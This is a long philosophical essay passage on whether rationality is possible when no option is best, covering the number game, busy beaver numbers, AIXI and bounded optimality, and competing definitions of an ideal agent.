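Rowe's argument is about moral goodness, but Kraay notes that both steps in the inference from a better world to a better creator can also be about rationality. The standards for moral perfection and perfect rationality may differ. Someone can act morally without doing the morally best thing, but Tucker observes that philosophers seldom distinguish between being rational and being perfectly rational. Roy Sorensen, who rejects the distinction, holds that any choice is irrational when there is no best option. Slote thinks that asking the genie for a million units of welfare, rather than a million and one, is rational but not perfectly rational. Tucker thinks it can be perfectly rational to choose some arbitrarily high level.

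The comparison between Jove and Juno carries over to the number game, where two agents who use identical devices have the same expected utility and are equally rational whatever numbers come up. Ranking agents by expected utility also supports Rowe's view of Thor. If the creators' utilities match the values in the table, Thor's device has a higher expected utility than Jove's, and a creator with an even higher standard would do better than Thor.

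Other parts of the debate don't apply to rational agents. The Howard-Snyders' claim that a perfect being would want someone to love is about goodness, and an agent could be rational without loving anyone. Rowe argues that if there is an endless chain of better creators, God does not exist, but this depends on the traditional idea of God as unsurpassable. An endless chain of more rational agents means only that nobody is the most rational.

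Van Inwagen's defence of Susan is also harder to apply to rationality. Two mothers may love their sons equally and be equally good even if one named a larger number. But both want their sons to be as safe as possible, and the one who named the smaller number could have made her son safer without giving anything up. By her own preferences, she made the worse choice. We can agree with van Inwagen that she is a perfect mother and still think that the other mother chose more rationally.

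## Agents with limited computing power

Players of the number game can name any number without effort, which no physical agent can do. A woman who plans to leave Hell after n days has to keep count of them, and some values of n are too large for her to count to. In *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, Armstrong argues that because of limits like this, a real agent has a best choice.

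Armstrong imagines that the agent has an hour to think before she answers God. In that time she can consider only finitely many options and estimate the expected utility of each. She could pick a number N and accept every offer until day N, promise herself to refuse them all, accept today's offer and hope that something turns up, or think for another hour. If she knows that she never keeps her resolutions, she should refuse at once, and if she always keeps them, she should pick a large N. Armstrong assumes only that she is subject to the laws of nature. He chose an hour for convenience, but if she plans one second at a time, thinking for another second will nearly always look best.

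This doesn't yet solve the problem. If the largest N she thinks of is a million, that may be the best option she has considered, but she could have thought of a billion. Armstrong's stronger claim covers every policy she could carry out. If her mind is finite, there are finitely many of these too, so one of them brings the most utility, and if she follows it, she could not have done better by thinking of something else. He admits that she probably won't find this policy or anything close to it.

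Armstrong concludes that the puzzle involves infinitely many agents, not infinitely many options. Each agent has a best policy, but agents with more memory or better methods can get more utility. Andreas Giger objected that looking for limits on storage or computing power only avoids the real problem. His objection is a fair defence of the number game, whose players have no such limits. But real agents do have them, and we can learn something from Armstrong's reply about the choices they face.

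### How long a limited agent can keep count

Suppose an agent in Hell has ten bits of memory, which can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, and nothing around it shows the date. If its memory is in the same arrangement on two evenings, it will repeat the days between them forever. To leave at all, it must therefore refuse an offer by the 1,024th evening, after at most 1,023 days. The best policy is easy to find, because the agent can count the days in binary and leave when it runs out of numbers.

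It can do better with a coin. If it flips the coin ten times every evening and leaves only if every flip lands heads, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving each time. It stays for 1,023 days on average but never has to count past ten. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggested rolling a large number of dice after losing count, and starting to count again unless they all showed 1.

Armstrong's claim that adding chance to the agent changes nothing is right if the agent has a fair coin and a limited memory, because it still has only finitely many policies. If the agent could instead leave each evening with any probability p, it would stay for (1 − p)/p days on average, which is 9 days if p is 1/10 and 99 days if p is 1/100. A smaller p is always better, except that an agent with p = 0 never leaves. So even an agent with no memory could lack a best policy, and Armstrong's argument also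 needs a limit on how finely the agent can adjust its chances.

### The busy beaver function

An agent with a fixed set of rules can count much further if it has an unlimited supply of paper. Alan Turing's model of a computer, the Turing machine, is such an agent. It moves along an endless tape of squares, each marked 0 or 1, and is always in one of n states. For each combination of state and symbol, it has an instruction either to halt, or to write a symbol, move one square left or right, and go into a specified state. Some machines halt and others run forever.

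Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function, S(n), in 1962. It is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before it halts, starting from a tape of zeros. If an agent with n states takes one step a day, S(n) is the largest number of days it can stay in Hell and still leave.

| States | Possible machines | Longest run that ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
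| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | about 7 billion | 107 |
| 5 | about 16.7 trillion | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 60 quadrillion | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 |

The number of machines is (4n + 1)²ⁿ, because a machine has 2n instructions and there are 4n + 1 possibilities for each.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady predicted a year later that nobody would ever prove this was the longest run. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that it is. By leaving out redundant machines, they reduced the 16.7 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 and settled whether each one halts. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

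Nobody knows the value for six states. In the table, 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. To reach the bound, we start with a tower of about eight tens, build a second with as many tens as the value of the first, and then a third with as many tens as the value of the second. A contributor called mxdys found the record machine in June 2025, according to *BB(6)*, a page kept by bbchallenge, the online collaboration behind the five-state proof. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that mxdys had set the previous record nine days earlier. More than 600 six-state machines, not counting equivalent ones, remain undecided.

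One property of the function that is important for Armstrong's purposes is that every size has a best machine, since there are finitely many machines of each size and some of them halt.

However, no general procedure can find the best machine. If we could calculate S(n), we could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps and, if it was still running, know that it would never halt. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. An agent that tests its policies by simulating them therefore cannot always tell whether a policy that is still running after a billion steps is the best one it has or one that never leaves Hell. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that halts only if the usual axioms of mathematics lead to a contradiction, so those axioms cannot establish the value of S(748) unless they are inconsistent.

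The function also increases without limit. We can take the longest-running n-state machine and, wherever it would halt, send it to an extra state that halts on the next step. The new machine runs for one step longer, so S(n + 1) is at least S(n) + 1. A few more states can increase the function's value enormously. bbchallenge's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports a 13-state machine that surpasses Graham's number, which is far too large to write as an ordinary tower of powers.

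Armstrong suggests that an agent that can't calculate its busy beaver number could use the Ackermann function, which grows very quickly but can be calculated by a computer. This gets the agent out of Hell, but any function a computer can calculate eventually becomes smaller than S(n). If one were always at least S(n), we could again solve the halting problem by running machines for that many steps. Large enough agents that follow Armstrong's suggestion therefore leave much earlier than the best agents of their size.

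These limits matter less to an agent that only has to describe its number. One commenter wanted to name the reciprocal of the busy beaver number for Graham's number, which is a definite number with a short description, although nobody could calculate it. Omega might accept it, but a woman in Hell could not use the description to count her days. Even an agent that only has to describe its number can name only finitely many numbers if it is limited to a certain number of symbols in a precise notation, so there is a largest number it can name. Another commenter named the largest number they could program from memory and said they could program much larger ones if they were allowed to look things up on the internet.

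### A being without limits

Armstrong thinks that God, or any being capable of hypercomputation, has no solution to these problems, because its options really are infinite. Hypercomputation means calculating things that no Turing machine can, such as whether any given Turing machine halts.

He is right about God, but a being lacks a best policy only if there is no limit on the policies it can carry out, and hypercomputation alone doesn't remove that limit. Suppose we give every n-state machine a device that answers any question about whether a Turing machine halts. These machines can calculate S(n), and some of them halt only after running much longer than any ordinary halting machine of the same size. But there are still finitely many of them, so one of them runs the longest before halting.

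Armstrong's reply therefore doesn't refute casebash's argument, which stipulates players without limits. But it does show that the same conclusion may not hold for people or computers.

### A maximum that no program reaches

Armstrong compares his endless series of agents with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI can learn to act in any environment that a computer could simulate, and it has unlimited computing power.

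Like de Blanc's agent, AIXI acts and observes in turn, and gives a positive weight to every environment it might be in. At each step it chooses from a finite menu of actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. In one version, an environment whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of 1/2ᴷ, so an environment that takes 13 bits to describe has an eighth of the weight of one that takes 10. As AIXI acts, environments that predicted its experience well gain weight at the expense of the others. AIXI follows the policy π with the highest average value:

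V(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The sum runs over the environments ν, w(ν) is the weight of environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward that policy π earns in it. Later rewards count for less. For example, a reward at step t might count for 1/2ᵗ of its size, so all rewards after the first ten steps together count for at most 1/1,024.

A best policy exists because rewards have an upper limit and the distant future counts for very little. At the first step AIXI has finitely many actions, and for each there is a supremum of what it could earn by continuing in different ways. AIXI takes an action with the highest supremum, and does the same after every observation. After k steps it has lost nothing by its choices, and whatever it could still lose counts for at most 1/2ᵏ. Since this is true for every k, the policy reaches the supremum. Without a limit on rewards, their sum might be infinite or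 undefined, as de Blanc showed.

So AIXI is a most rational agent, at least for anyone who shares its weights and its way of valuing rewards. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no computer program could be AIXI. If one could, another program could simulate it and create an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent does anything else. Since a program can create this environment, AIXI gives it some positive weight w from the start. In this environment, AIXI would gradually learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But doing something else would be worth at least w, so AIXI would eventually do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the environment correctly predicts its actions.

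### Whether a better approximation always exists

Armstrong claims that for any computable agent that approximates AIXI, other agents approximate it better and so have higher expected utility.

Most of the argument comes from Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). A program can store AIXI's first k actions in a table, with an entry for each series of observations and rewards it might receive, and do anything afterwards. If rewards count half as much at each step as at the step before, the table's value is within 1/2ᵏ of AIXI's, which is the maximum. A table for 10 steps is within about 0.001 of the maximum, and a table for 20 steps is within about 0.000001. So a long enough table beats any program that falls short of the maximum.

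Whether Armstrong is right then depends on whether every program falls short of the maximum. Suppose the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps and doesn't care what happens afterwards. A table of AIXI's first m actions is then finite, and a program that contains it reaches the maximum. Nothing beats that program, so Armstrong's claim is false in this case. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI isn't computable still applies to finite lifetimes, but it shows that no single program computes the right policy for every m.

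If the agent always gives some weight to the future, however distant, no program reaches the maximum. A program that did would have to act optimally in every situation its own policy might lead to, and the environment that punishes predictable behaviour makes this impossible. Armstrong is then right that for every computable approximation there is a better one.

The programs can come as close as they like to AIXI's performance without reaching it, just as players who may name any number below 100 can come as close as they like to 100. AIXI beats all the programs, but it isn't a program itself. In the number game without a cap, there is no comparable agent that beats all the players.

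The tables are much less useful than they sound. If each step can bring any of four combinations of observation and reward, a table for 20 steps needs about 367 billion entries. No program can work out the correct entries for tables of every length, so a good table exists in the same sense that the best six-state machine does. A table's value is also close to the maximum only when measured from the agent's starting point. After step k the agent may do something terrible, which is tolerable only because later rewards count for so little. Leike and Hutter show that, for some choices of weights and a small margin, no program can stay within that margin of the best value after every possible history.

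They still think an ideal agent should be approachable in a weaker sense, meaning that a program can make a first guess at the right action, keep revising it and eventually settle on the answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Hutter's original AIXI does not meet this condition when its future is endless. Leike and Hutter change how it values environments that might end and show that an agent within any chosen margin of the new maximum value meets the condition. Researchers have also built more practical approximations. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes one called MC-AIXI-CTW, which adapted to a range of environments without built-in knowledge of them.

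### How the choice of machine changes the best agent

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in, so AIXI's weights depend on which universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program) we use to define them. When AIXI only has to predict a sequence, the choice of machine changes how many mistakes it makes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that there is no such guarantee when AIXI has to act.

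For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once it deviates. Suppose AIXI gives this environment 100 times the weight of its ordinary mixture of environments. Deviating can then bring a reward only in the ordinary mixture, which has a weight of 1/101, so it is worth less than 0.01. AIXI will do nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than 0.01. During that time it can't learn that deviating would be harmless, because the ordinary environment and the punishing one look identical until it deviates.

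This can make AIXI worse than a much simpler agent. If it earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and its weights favour a policy that gets only every third bit right, it will average 1/3 per bit, while an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by V(π). Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI defined with one universal machine can score almost the lowest possible value when we measure it with another. They also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, we can choose a universal machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as we like. So to rank agents by V(π), we have to agree on their starting beliefs as well as their preferences.

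If we avoid the weights by calling an agent optimal when no other does at least as well in every environment and better in one, then every policy is optimal, and the test doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. This is because wherever two policies first differ, each has some environment that rewards its action for ever and punishes the other's. Neither policy therefore beats the other, just as neither agent did when each was better in one of two problems.

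One response is to look for a natural universal machine, but Leike and Hutter report that a notable attempt failed. Another is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also warns about bad weights and mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. However, an agent that explores by trying everything may try something it can't recover from.

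Limiting AIXI's computing power does not remove the problem. AIXItl is a version of AIXI with limits on the length and running time of its programs, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes weights that stop it from taking any action.

### The best program for a given machine

AIXI's definition specifies the actions it takes but leaves out the computation needed to choose them. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard, bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected utility in the environments it will face. The time the program spends deciding counts against it if the world changes in the meantime. For example, a chess program with a minute left on its clock should play a good move now even if an hour's calculation would find a better one.

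Only finitely many programs can fit on a machine with limited memory, so if each has a finite expected utility, one of them is best. Armstrong's reasoning is the same, but bounded optimality compares a program only with others for the same machine. The agent doesn't have to find the best program itself, which might take far more computing power than it has. A designer with a larger computer could find it, or the agent could have it by luck.

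Russell and Subramanian also recognised that the exact best program is usually too hard to find, so they defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any program on the original machine once problems become hard enough. A designer can then ignore small inefficiencies without accepting a program that falls ever further behind.

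Bounded optimality also separates an agent's resources from how well it uses them. Without a coin, an agent with ten bits of memory can wait at most 1,023 days before leaving Hell, and one with eleven bits can wait at most 2,047. If the first leaves after 1,023 days and the second after 1,500, the second gets more utility, but only the first has made the best use of its memory.

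## How ideal rationality can be defined when no agent is best

Bounded optimality gives a physical agent a standard it can meet, because only finitely many programs fit on its machine. The players of the number game have no such limit, so we need either another standard for them or a reason to do without one.

Suppose Una and Gus each play the number game once. Una names 1 and Gus names 10¹⁰⁰. They have the same preferences, both understand the rules, and in every other problem they take a best option whenever there is one. Nearly everyone would say Gus played better. It is harder to say whether he played perfectly, or whether Una played irrationally or just less well. The answers depend on what we mean by an ideal agent.

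| What the ideal is | Una, who names 1 | Gus, who names 10¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that always takes a best option | Not ideal | Not ideal |
| An agent that takes a best option whenever there is one | Ideal | Ideal |
| Nothing, because agents are only more or less rational | Less rational | More rational |
| An agent with a sound procedure or coherent preferences | Depends on how she chose | Depends on how he chose |
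| An agent that takes a best option, in a theory that covers only menus with one | No verdict | No verdict |
| An endless series of ever better choices | Falls short | Falls short |

### Taking the best option

*The Number Choosing Game* uses Wikipedia's definition of a rational agent as one that always chooses the action with the best expected outcome among those open to it. Neither Una nor Gus qualifies, because Una could have named 2 and Gus could have named 10¹⁰⁰ + 1. In the discussion, casebash first defined a perfectly rational agent as one that is more rational than any other, then accepted evand's correction that it need only be *at least as* rational as any other. The correction prevents two agents that both took a million over 999 from disqualifying each other, but Una and Gus still don't qualify.

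Critics such as dxu said that this definition begs the question, since a game with no maximum obviously has no maximiser. casebash gave a good answer to a similar complaint from Usul, saying that one can prove a claim by showing that it is equivalent to an obvious one, and that people often assume perfectly rational agents exist without noticing the assumption. casebash guessed that about half of LessWrong's members would say that perfect rationality exists.

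James Miller, another commenter, asked why casebash didn't imagine a universe where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and tell the agent to pick the best letter. casebash replied that such a universe would have different laws of logic. A better reply is that circular preferences are themselves flawed, whereas Una and Gus have no flaw in how they rank the numbers and still have no best one to pick.

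That reply also gives us a reason to doubt the definition, because it means that Una and Gus fail through no fault of their own. Wedgwood treats the requirements of rationality as a kind of "ought". He doubts that rationality could require us to have infinitely many preferences, since that may not be possible for beings like us. Naming a largest number is certainly not possible. The definition can still describe an agent that would be ideal if it existed, but then we can't criticize Gus for failing to be that agent.

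The commenter Slider avoided this difficulty by defining a perfect agent as one that takes a best option whenever there is one. Slider called an option a "sucker" option if another available option would bring more utility. An agent that never takes sucker options can't play the game, because every number is one, but Slider's perfect agent can. Slider concluded that winning is different from not losing. casebash insisted that a perfect agent never takes a sucker option, but this only restates the definition that Slider wanted to replace.

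Slider's definition agrees with ordinary decision theory wherever there is a best option, and it requires nothing impossible where there isn't. If two options tie for best, an agent loses nothing by picking either, but Una could have had 10¹⁰⁰ as easily as 1. Silver_Swift was therefore only partly right to think that a menu with no best option threatens perfect rationality no more than a menu with several. Silver_Swift came close to admitting the problem by saying that there might be no practical difference between a perfectly rational agent and one that takes the best option if there is one and otherwise "explodes violently". The exploding agent meets Slider's definition as well as Gus does. Gus could meet a satisficer's threshold that Una and the exploding agent fail, but somebody would have to choose that threshold.

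Slider's definition can also be impossible to meet when every single choice has a best option. Bacon (2011) describes series of decisions in which an agent can respond rationally to any one choice but not to all of them. For example, suppose Una chooses whether to press a button at one minute past noon, half a minute past, a quarter of a minute past, and so on, so that there is no first occasion. Each time, she earns 1 by pressing if she has never pressed before, and 1 by not pressing if she has.

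Suppose she gets every choice right. If she pressed on some occasion, she had never pressed before. But then she should have pressed on the occasion just before that one, and she didn't. If she never pressed at all, she was wrong every time. So she must get at least one choice wrong, although each choice is easy.

We could treat the whole series as one problem, as we did with Satan's apple. Una might press on every thousandth occasion, counting back from one minute past noon. She would then be right on all the other occasions, and she could do better still by leaving out one of the presses. The series has no best option, so Slider's definition no longer requires anything of her.

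### More rational without most rational

gjm's proposal was to keep "more rational" and give up "most rational". We already treat "larger" this way when we talk about whole numbers. Gus is more rational than Una, someone who names 10²⁰⁰ is more rational than Gus, and nobody is the most rational. This matches what most people would say about the two players. It doesn't tell us whether Una's choice was rational or irrational, only that it was less rational than his.

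Some philosophers think this question has a harsh answer. Siscoe's *Rational Supererogation and Epistemic Permissivism* relies on a distinction linguists draw between adjectives like "long", whose scales have no top, and adjectives like "closed", whose scales do. If two pipes differ slightly in length, you can point to the long one, but if two doors are both ajar, you can't point to the closed one, even if one is nearly shut.

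Siscoe argues that "rational", applied to beliefs, works like "closed", so only a belief at the top of the scale is rational. If this also holds for choices, Gus's choice can be more rational than Una's, just as one open door can be more closed than another, but neither choice is rational. casebash's conclusion would then be too weak, because nobody who plays the game would be rational at all.

We can reserve "shut" for doors at the top of the scale because a door can be fully shut, but the number game has no top of the scale for an agent to reach. It may be better to say that in this game "rational" works like "long", which doesn't require a maximum, or that we need a different word. Siscoe also leaves open whether "rational" works differently when we apply it to people, as we do here.

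Siscoe argues against the philosopher Han Li, who thinks a belief can be rational even if a better one was available. In Li's example, Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson have the same evidence and only Holmes solves the case, but it seems wrong to call Watson irrational. Even if Li is right about Watson, who wasn't clever enough to reach Holmes's solution, Una doesn't have that excuse, because she could have named Gus's number without any effort.

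### Judging how an agent chooses

We might judge agents by how they choose rather than by what they get. Wedgwood holds that rationality belongs to real mental states and processes, and as we saw, Jove and Juno can be equally good even though Juno's device happened to pick a better world. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, discusses an example that makes the same point about belief. Two logic students consider a formula that is a logical truth, though neither knows it. One is certain that it is true, and the other gives it a probability of 0.5. The first student is right, but many of us would say the second is the rational one.

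One version of this approach requires only that an agent's preferences be coherent. They must be transitive, for example, and if she prefers 2 to 1, she must also prefer a gamble that pays 2 if it rains to one that pays 1 if it rains, provided both pay the same if it stays dry. Una and Gus both pass this test, but it is weak. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, points out that conspiracy theorists and outstanding forecasters may both have perfectly coherent beliefs, although the forecasters' beliefs are much better guides to action. We could strengthen the test by requiring an agent's choices to fit her preferences, but then Una and Gus both fail, because each passed over numbers they preferred.

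Another definition judges an agent by its procedure. The commenter kithpendragon thought that a rational agent needs a sensible rule for when to stop, and that if two agents both follow such rules, the one that gets more utility isn't more rational for that reason. When casebash asked whether an agent that took only 1 unit of utility could be perfectly rational, kithpendragon said it might be.

This is a reasonable view of people, who have more useful things to do than recite digits. In the number game, however, we can improve any rule by adding 1 to its result, as we did with the random draws. If following a better rule makes an agent more rational, we again have an endless chain of more rational agents. To avoid it, we would have to say that a rule is either sound or not, and explain what makes Gus's rule sound without mentioning how much utility it brings.

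Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, considers letting the rationality of an agent's behaviour depend on the deliberation behind it, but prefers to assess the two separately. If we do the same, it seems fair to say that Gus deliberated without making a mistake and still chose a worse option than he could have. But defining rationality by procedure then doesn't answer casebash's question, which was about the choice itself.

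### Leaving out menus with no best option

Vaniver wanted to mark the number game as unsolvable and move on. We can turn this into a definition by applying the theory of ideal agents only to menus that have a best option. Anyone who assumes an ideal agent must then show that one exists for the problems being studied, as casebash recommends in *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*. The commenter Viliam thought that studying the boundary between games that allow perfect rationality and games that don't might produce interesting theory.

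There is nothing wrong with a theory that covers only some cases. We don't reject the formula for the area of a triangle because it doesn't work for circles. Unlike Slider's approach, this one doesn't imply that Una is perfect, because it doesn't apply to either player. Silver_Swift also suggested excluding such problems, but found the idea unsatisfying.

Leaving the number game out of a theory of rationality is unsatisfying partly because the players still have to act. casebash distinguished asking an agent whether the game has a solution, to which it can correctly answer no, from asking what it will do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar complaint about problems like Death in Damascus. He wants decision theory to describe how to build an ideal agent for as many situations as possible, including those where whichever option the agent settles on stops looking best. For example,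 if Death predicts your destination correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill you at once if you can't make up your mind, you should surely just go to one of the cities. Likewise, a theory that leaves out the number game can't even establish that naming any positive number is better than naming nothing.

The boundary is also in an awkward place. If an agent may name any number up to and including 100, naming 1 is a serious mistake. If we remove only 100 from the options, the agent can still get as close to 100 as it likes, so naming 1 is almost as bad as before, yet it no longer counts as a mistake under the theory.

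### An endless series as the ideal

jimrandomh's proposal, as we saw, counts an endless series of decisions as optimal if it eventually matches or beats any decision the agent could make.

Such a series always exists if each option has a finite utility. When the supremum is finite, we can choose options that come within 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on of it. If an option reaches the supremum, we can repeat that one. When the supremum is infinite, we can choose options worth more than 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the number game, the series 1, 2, 3, … is optimal, and so is 10, 100, 1,000, …, because each eventually passes any number in the other. All the optimal series are equally good, so there is no endless ranking of ideals. jimrandomh thought this was the most promising approach.

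We already do something similar with the square root of 2. No fraction equals it, but the sequence 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … gets as close as anyone could want. A carpenter who needs three decimal places can use the third number. An agent can use an endless sequence of choices in the same way, because its deadline, limited memory or acceptable margin ε determines how far along the sequence to go.

Una and Gus have no similar way to decide where to stop. To use the series 1, 2, 3, …, Una has to choose which number to take, and later numbers are always better, so she faces the number game again. The series gives her a good reason to change her 1 to a larger number, but it gives her the same reason after every change. An agent that has to choose once can use the series to identify improvements, but not to decide when to stop making them.

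### How close an agent comes to the ideal

No human being is perfectly rational either, but some of us seem closer to it than others. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel asks why it is better to be less irrational if we can never be completely rational. She focuses mainly on credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Ideally rational credences must obey the laws of probability, so your credence that a coin will land heads and your credence that it will land tails should add up to 1.

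As Jackson explains, Staffel contrasts two kinds of goods. Coming second for your dream job gets you nothing, but when you learn a language, you benefit from every improvement even if you never speak it perfectly. Staffel argues that rationality is more like knowing a language.

Konek illustrates this with Joshua, whose credences in heads and tails are both 0.2. He will sell a bet that pays $1 on heads for 20 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails for the same price. Anyone who buys both pays him 40 cents and collects $1, so he is certain to lose 60 cents. If he raises both credences to 0.4, he can lose only 20 cents, and at 0.5 he loses nothing. His credences started a total of 0.6 away from 0.5 (0.3 each), and his loss shrinks as this distance does.

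We can measure rationality in this way even if no agent reaches the ideal, as long as there is a finite supremum. Suppose Una and Gus play Heaven or Hell with the same two numbers. Una names 1, so she goes to Hell for certain and her expected utility is 1 below the supremum. Gus has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of going to Hell, so his expected utility is only 1/10¹⁰⁰ below it. Nobody can play this game perfectly, but we can sensibly say that Gus is very close to perfect and Una isn't. Anyone who thinks that rational agents must have bounded utility can therefore keep Staffel's general idea for choices as well as credences.

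In the number game, the supremum is infinite and both players are infinitely far below it. A commenter on *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* suggested grading decisions from 1 to 100, adding that 95 would still be spectacular. casebash replied that any number you name leaves you infinitely far from perfect rationality. Hurka (2004) notes in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* that "good enough" can mean reasonably close to the best available outcome, and in that sense neither player's number is good enough.

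We could grade players on a scale from 0 to 1 by giving a player who names n a grade of n/(n + 1). Una would get 0.5 and Gus would get almost exactly 1. But we could equally use n/(n + 10¹⁰⁰), which gives Gus 0.5 and Una almost exactly 0. Both formulas put the players in the right order, and the players' preferences give us no reason to choose one over the other. So we can't say that Gus is nearly perfect or that he is halfway to perfect.

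We can still say how far apart two players are. Gus is ahead of Una by 10¹⁰⁰ − 1, and someone who names 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ is ahead of Gus by about twice as much. Staffel's reason for wanting to be more rational also still holds, because each improvement brings a further benefit whether or not there is an ideal to reach. Jackson regrets that Staffel's theory only grades thinkers and doesn't tell them how to improve, whereas players in the number game all know how to improve but can't be graded.

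Another way to measure irrationality is to add up an agent's faults. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compares measures of how far an agent's credences are from the nearest coherent ones with measures of how much a bookmaker could make the agent lose. We can calculate Joshua's loss of 60 cents without working out which credences he should have had. But if Una and Gus have coherent credences, a bookmaker can't exploit either of them, so both get perfect marks. We can use this method to find faults they have elsewhere, but we can't use it to assess the numbers they named.

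Even where an ideal exists, an agent that gets closer to it may make worse decisions. Suppose Joshua knows that his coin has only a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and he has to choose between two bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected utility, given the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he correctly chooses G. If he moves both credences to 0.5, they become coherent, but F now looks better to him, at 3.5 against 2.5 for G. Konek concludes that Joshua should instead move towards 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, which are also coherent and match the chances. So he needs to approach the right ideal rather than just any ideal.

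### Ranking agents across many problems

So far Una and Gus have differed only in the number game. Suppose they also have to decide whether to take an umbrella. Una takes hers, which has an expected utility of 5, while Gus leaves his at home, which has an expected utility of 4.

| Agent | Umbrella | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| Una | 5 | 1 |
| Gus | 4 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

Each of them does better in one problem, so neither outranks the other unless we decide how much each problem counts. Adding up the results puts Gus far ahead, but that assumes that they are certain to face both problems. Suppose instead that an agent faces the number game with probability p and the umbrella problem otherwise. Una then has the higher expected utility if

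5(1 − p) + p > 4(1 − p) + 10¹⁰⁰p

which simplifies to p < 1/10¹⁰⁰. Someone who thinks that the chance of meeting a host like Omega is smaller than that should prefer to be Una, and someone who thinks it is larger should prefer to be Gus. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on weights like these, which is why the choice of universal machine makes so much difference to it.

The weights may also have to cover the other players' choices. In *Higher than the most high*, you play the larger-integer contest against Mrs X. If she names 10⁵⁰, Gus would beat her and Una wouldn't. If she names 10²⁰⁰, both would lose, and Gus would gain nothing by naming a larger number than Una.

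We shouldn't expect to be able to rank every pair of agents if even options can't always be ranked. Wedgwood thinks that the kind of value that guides rational choice sometimes gives only a partial ranking, and that how two options compare can depend on which other options are available. He holds that if neither the army nor the church is the better career, and a second army job then comes up that pays $500 more, the church becomes more choiceworthy than the original army job.

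A problem that rewards a particular procedure can reverse a ranking. Suppose both players take their umbrellas, so that Gus outranks Una. A second host then examines how they make decisions and gives 10²⁰⁰ utility to anyone whose rule is to name 1. Una ends up with far more utility than Gus. If they didn't know about this host, she was lucky, as Juno was. If they did know, naming 1 was a better choice than naming 10¹⁰⁰, and Una ranks above Gus. But a finite reward can't make her the best, because a player could always do better by naming a large enough number, such as 10²⁰¹ in this case.

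casebash expected a perfectly rational agent to outperform every other, provided that the scenario doesn't explicitly punish rationality. Without that condition, a host could make any procedure look foolish by penalising the agents that use it. But to apply the condition, we have to know which procedures are rational before we look at the results, so we can't define a rational agent simply as one that gets the most utility.
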